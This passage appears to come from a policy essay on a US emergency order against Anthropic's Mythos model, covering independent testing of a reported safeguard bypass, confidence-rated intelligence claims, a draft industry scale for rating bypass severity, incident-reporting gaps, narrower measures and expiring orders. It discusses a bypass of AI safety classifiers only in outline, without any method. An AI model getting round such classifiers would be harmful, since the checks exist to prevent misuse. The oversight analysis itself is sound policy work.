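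Secrecy is a good reason to withhold evidence about p, such as the identity of a source, but a much weaker reason to withhold evidence about s. Anyone can test whether other models can do the same thing, and this question was the main point of disagreement between Anthropic and the administration.

### How a government could check first

On the evening of the order, Anthropic wrote that it had already confirmed that other models, including GPT-5.5, had the abilities described in the report. CAISI could probably have run the same comparison in about a day. It had experience with Anthropic's models, and in July it assessed Kimi K3 with the UK AI Security Institute. Outside evaluators like these have less reason than Anthropic to play down a finding, and less than a competitor to exaggerate it.

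An intelligence assessment with the usual statement of confidence would have suited the suspicion about China better. A sentence such as "We have low confidence that a China-linked organisation had access to Mythos" would have helped Congress decide how seriously to take the suspicion without revealing anything about sources. US agencies can publish such judgements, as they did about the Chinese government in September's advisory on distillation.

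It would also help to have a common scale for how serious a bypass is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four questions:

- How much does the bypass add to what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can others find it?

Amazon's finding would score low on the first two if Anthropic's tests were right, but perhaps higher on the third, since press accounts suggest the method was simple. The companies drafting the scale have an interest in low scores, so a government would need its own testers to apply it.

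Reporting duties could give officials better information before a crisis, but they have gaps. A 2022 US law directs CISA to require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, but victims often cannot say whether an AI model was involved. California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It counts stolen weights as such an incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a company might not have to report a leak until someone had used the model to hurt people. Requiring developers to tell a government agency about any suspected theft of weights would close that gap without making every rumour public.

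When officials must act before a claim is checked, they can choose a narrower measure. The table lists some options for the three claims behind the June order.

| Claim | Quick check | Narrower measure |
|---|---|---|
| The bypass exposes unusual abilities | Give other models the same task | Send security requests to a weaker model until there is a fix |
| A partner has worrying ties to China | Examine the logs of the partner's use | Cancel that partner's access |
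| Foreign military intelligence might obtain the model | An assessment with a stated confidence level | Require checks on customers in the countries concerned |

Officials and Anthropic had already used the second of these measures when the White House objected to SK Telecom's access. Anthropic cancelled it immediately, and other users noticed nothing. The first measure would also have been possible, since Anthropic's new classifier sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8 instead.

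An emergency order could also expire after a few days unless officials produced enough evidence to renew it. The senators asked for part of this in August, including notice to the company, a chance to submit technical evidence, deadlines for decisions and a way to appeal. The June order had no published end date, and the four House members had to ask Lutnick what Anthropic would need to do before the department would lift it.
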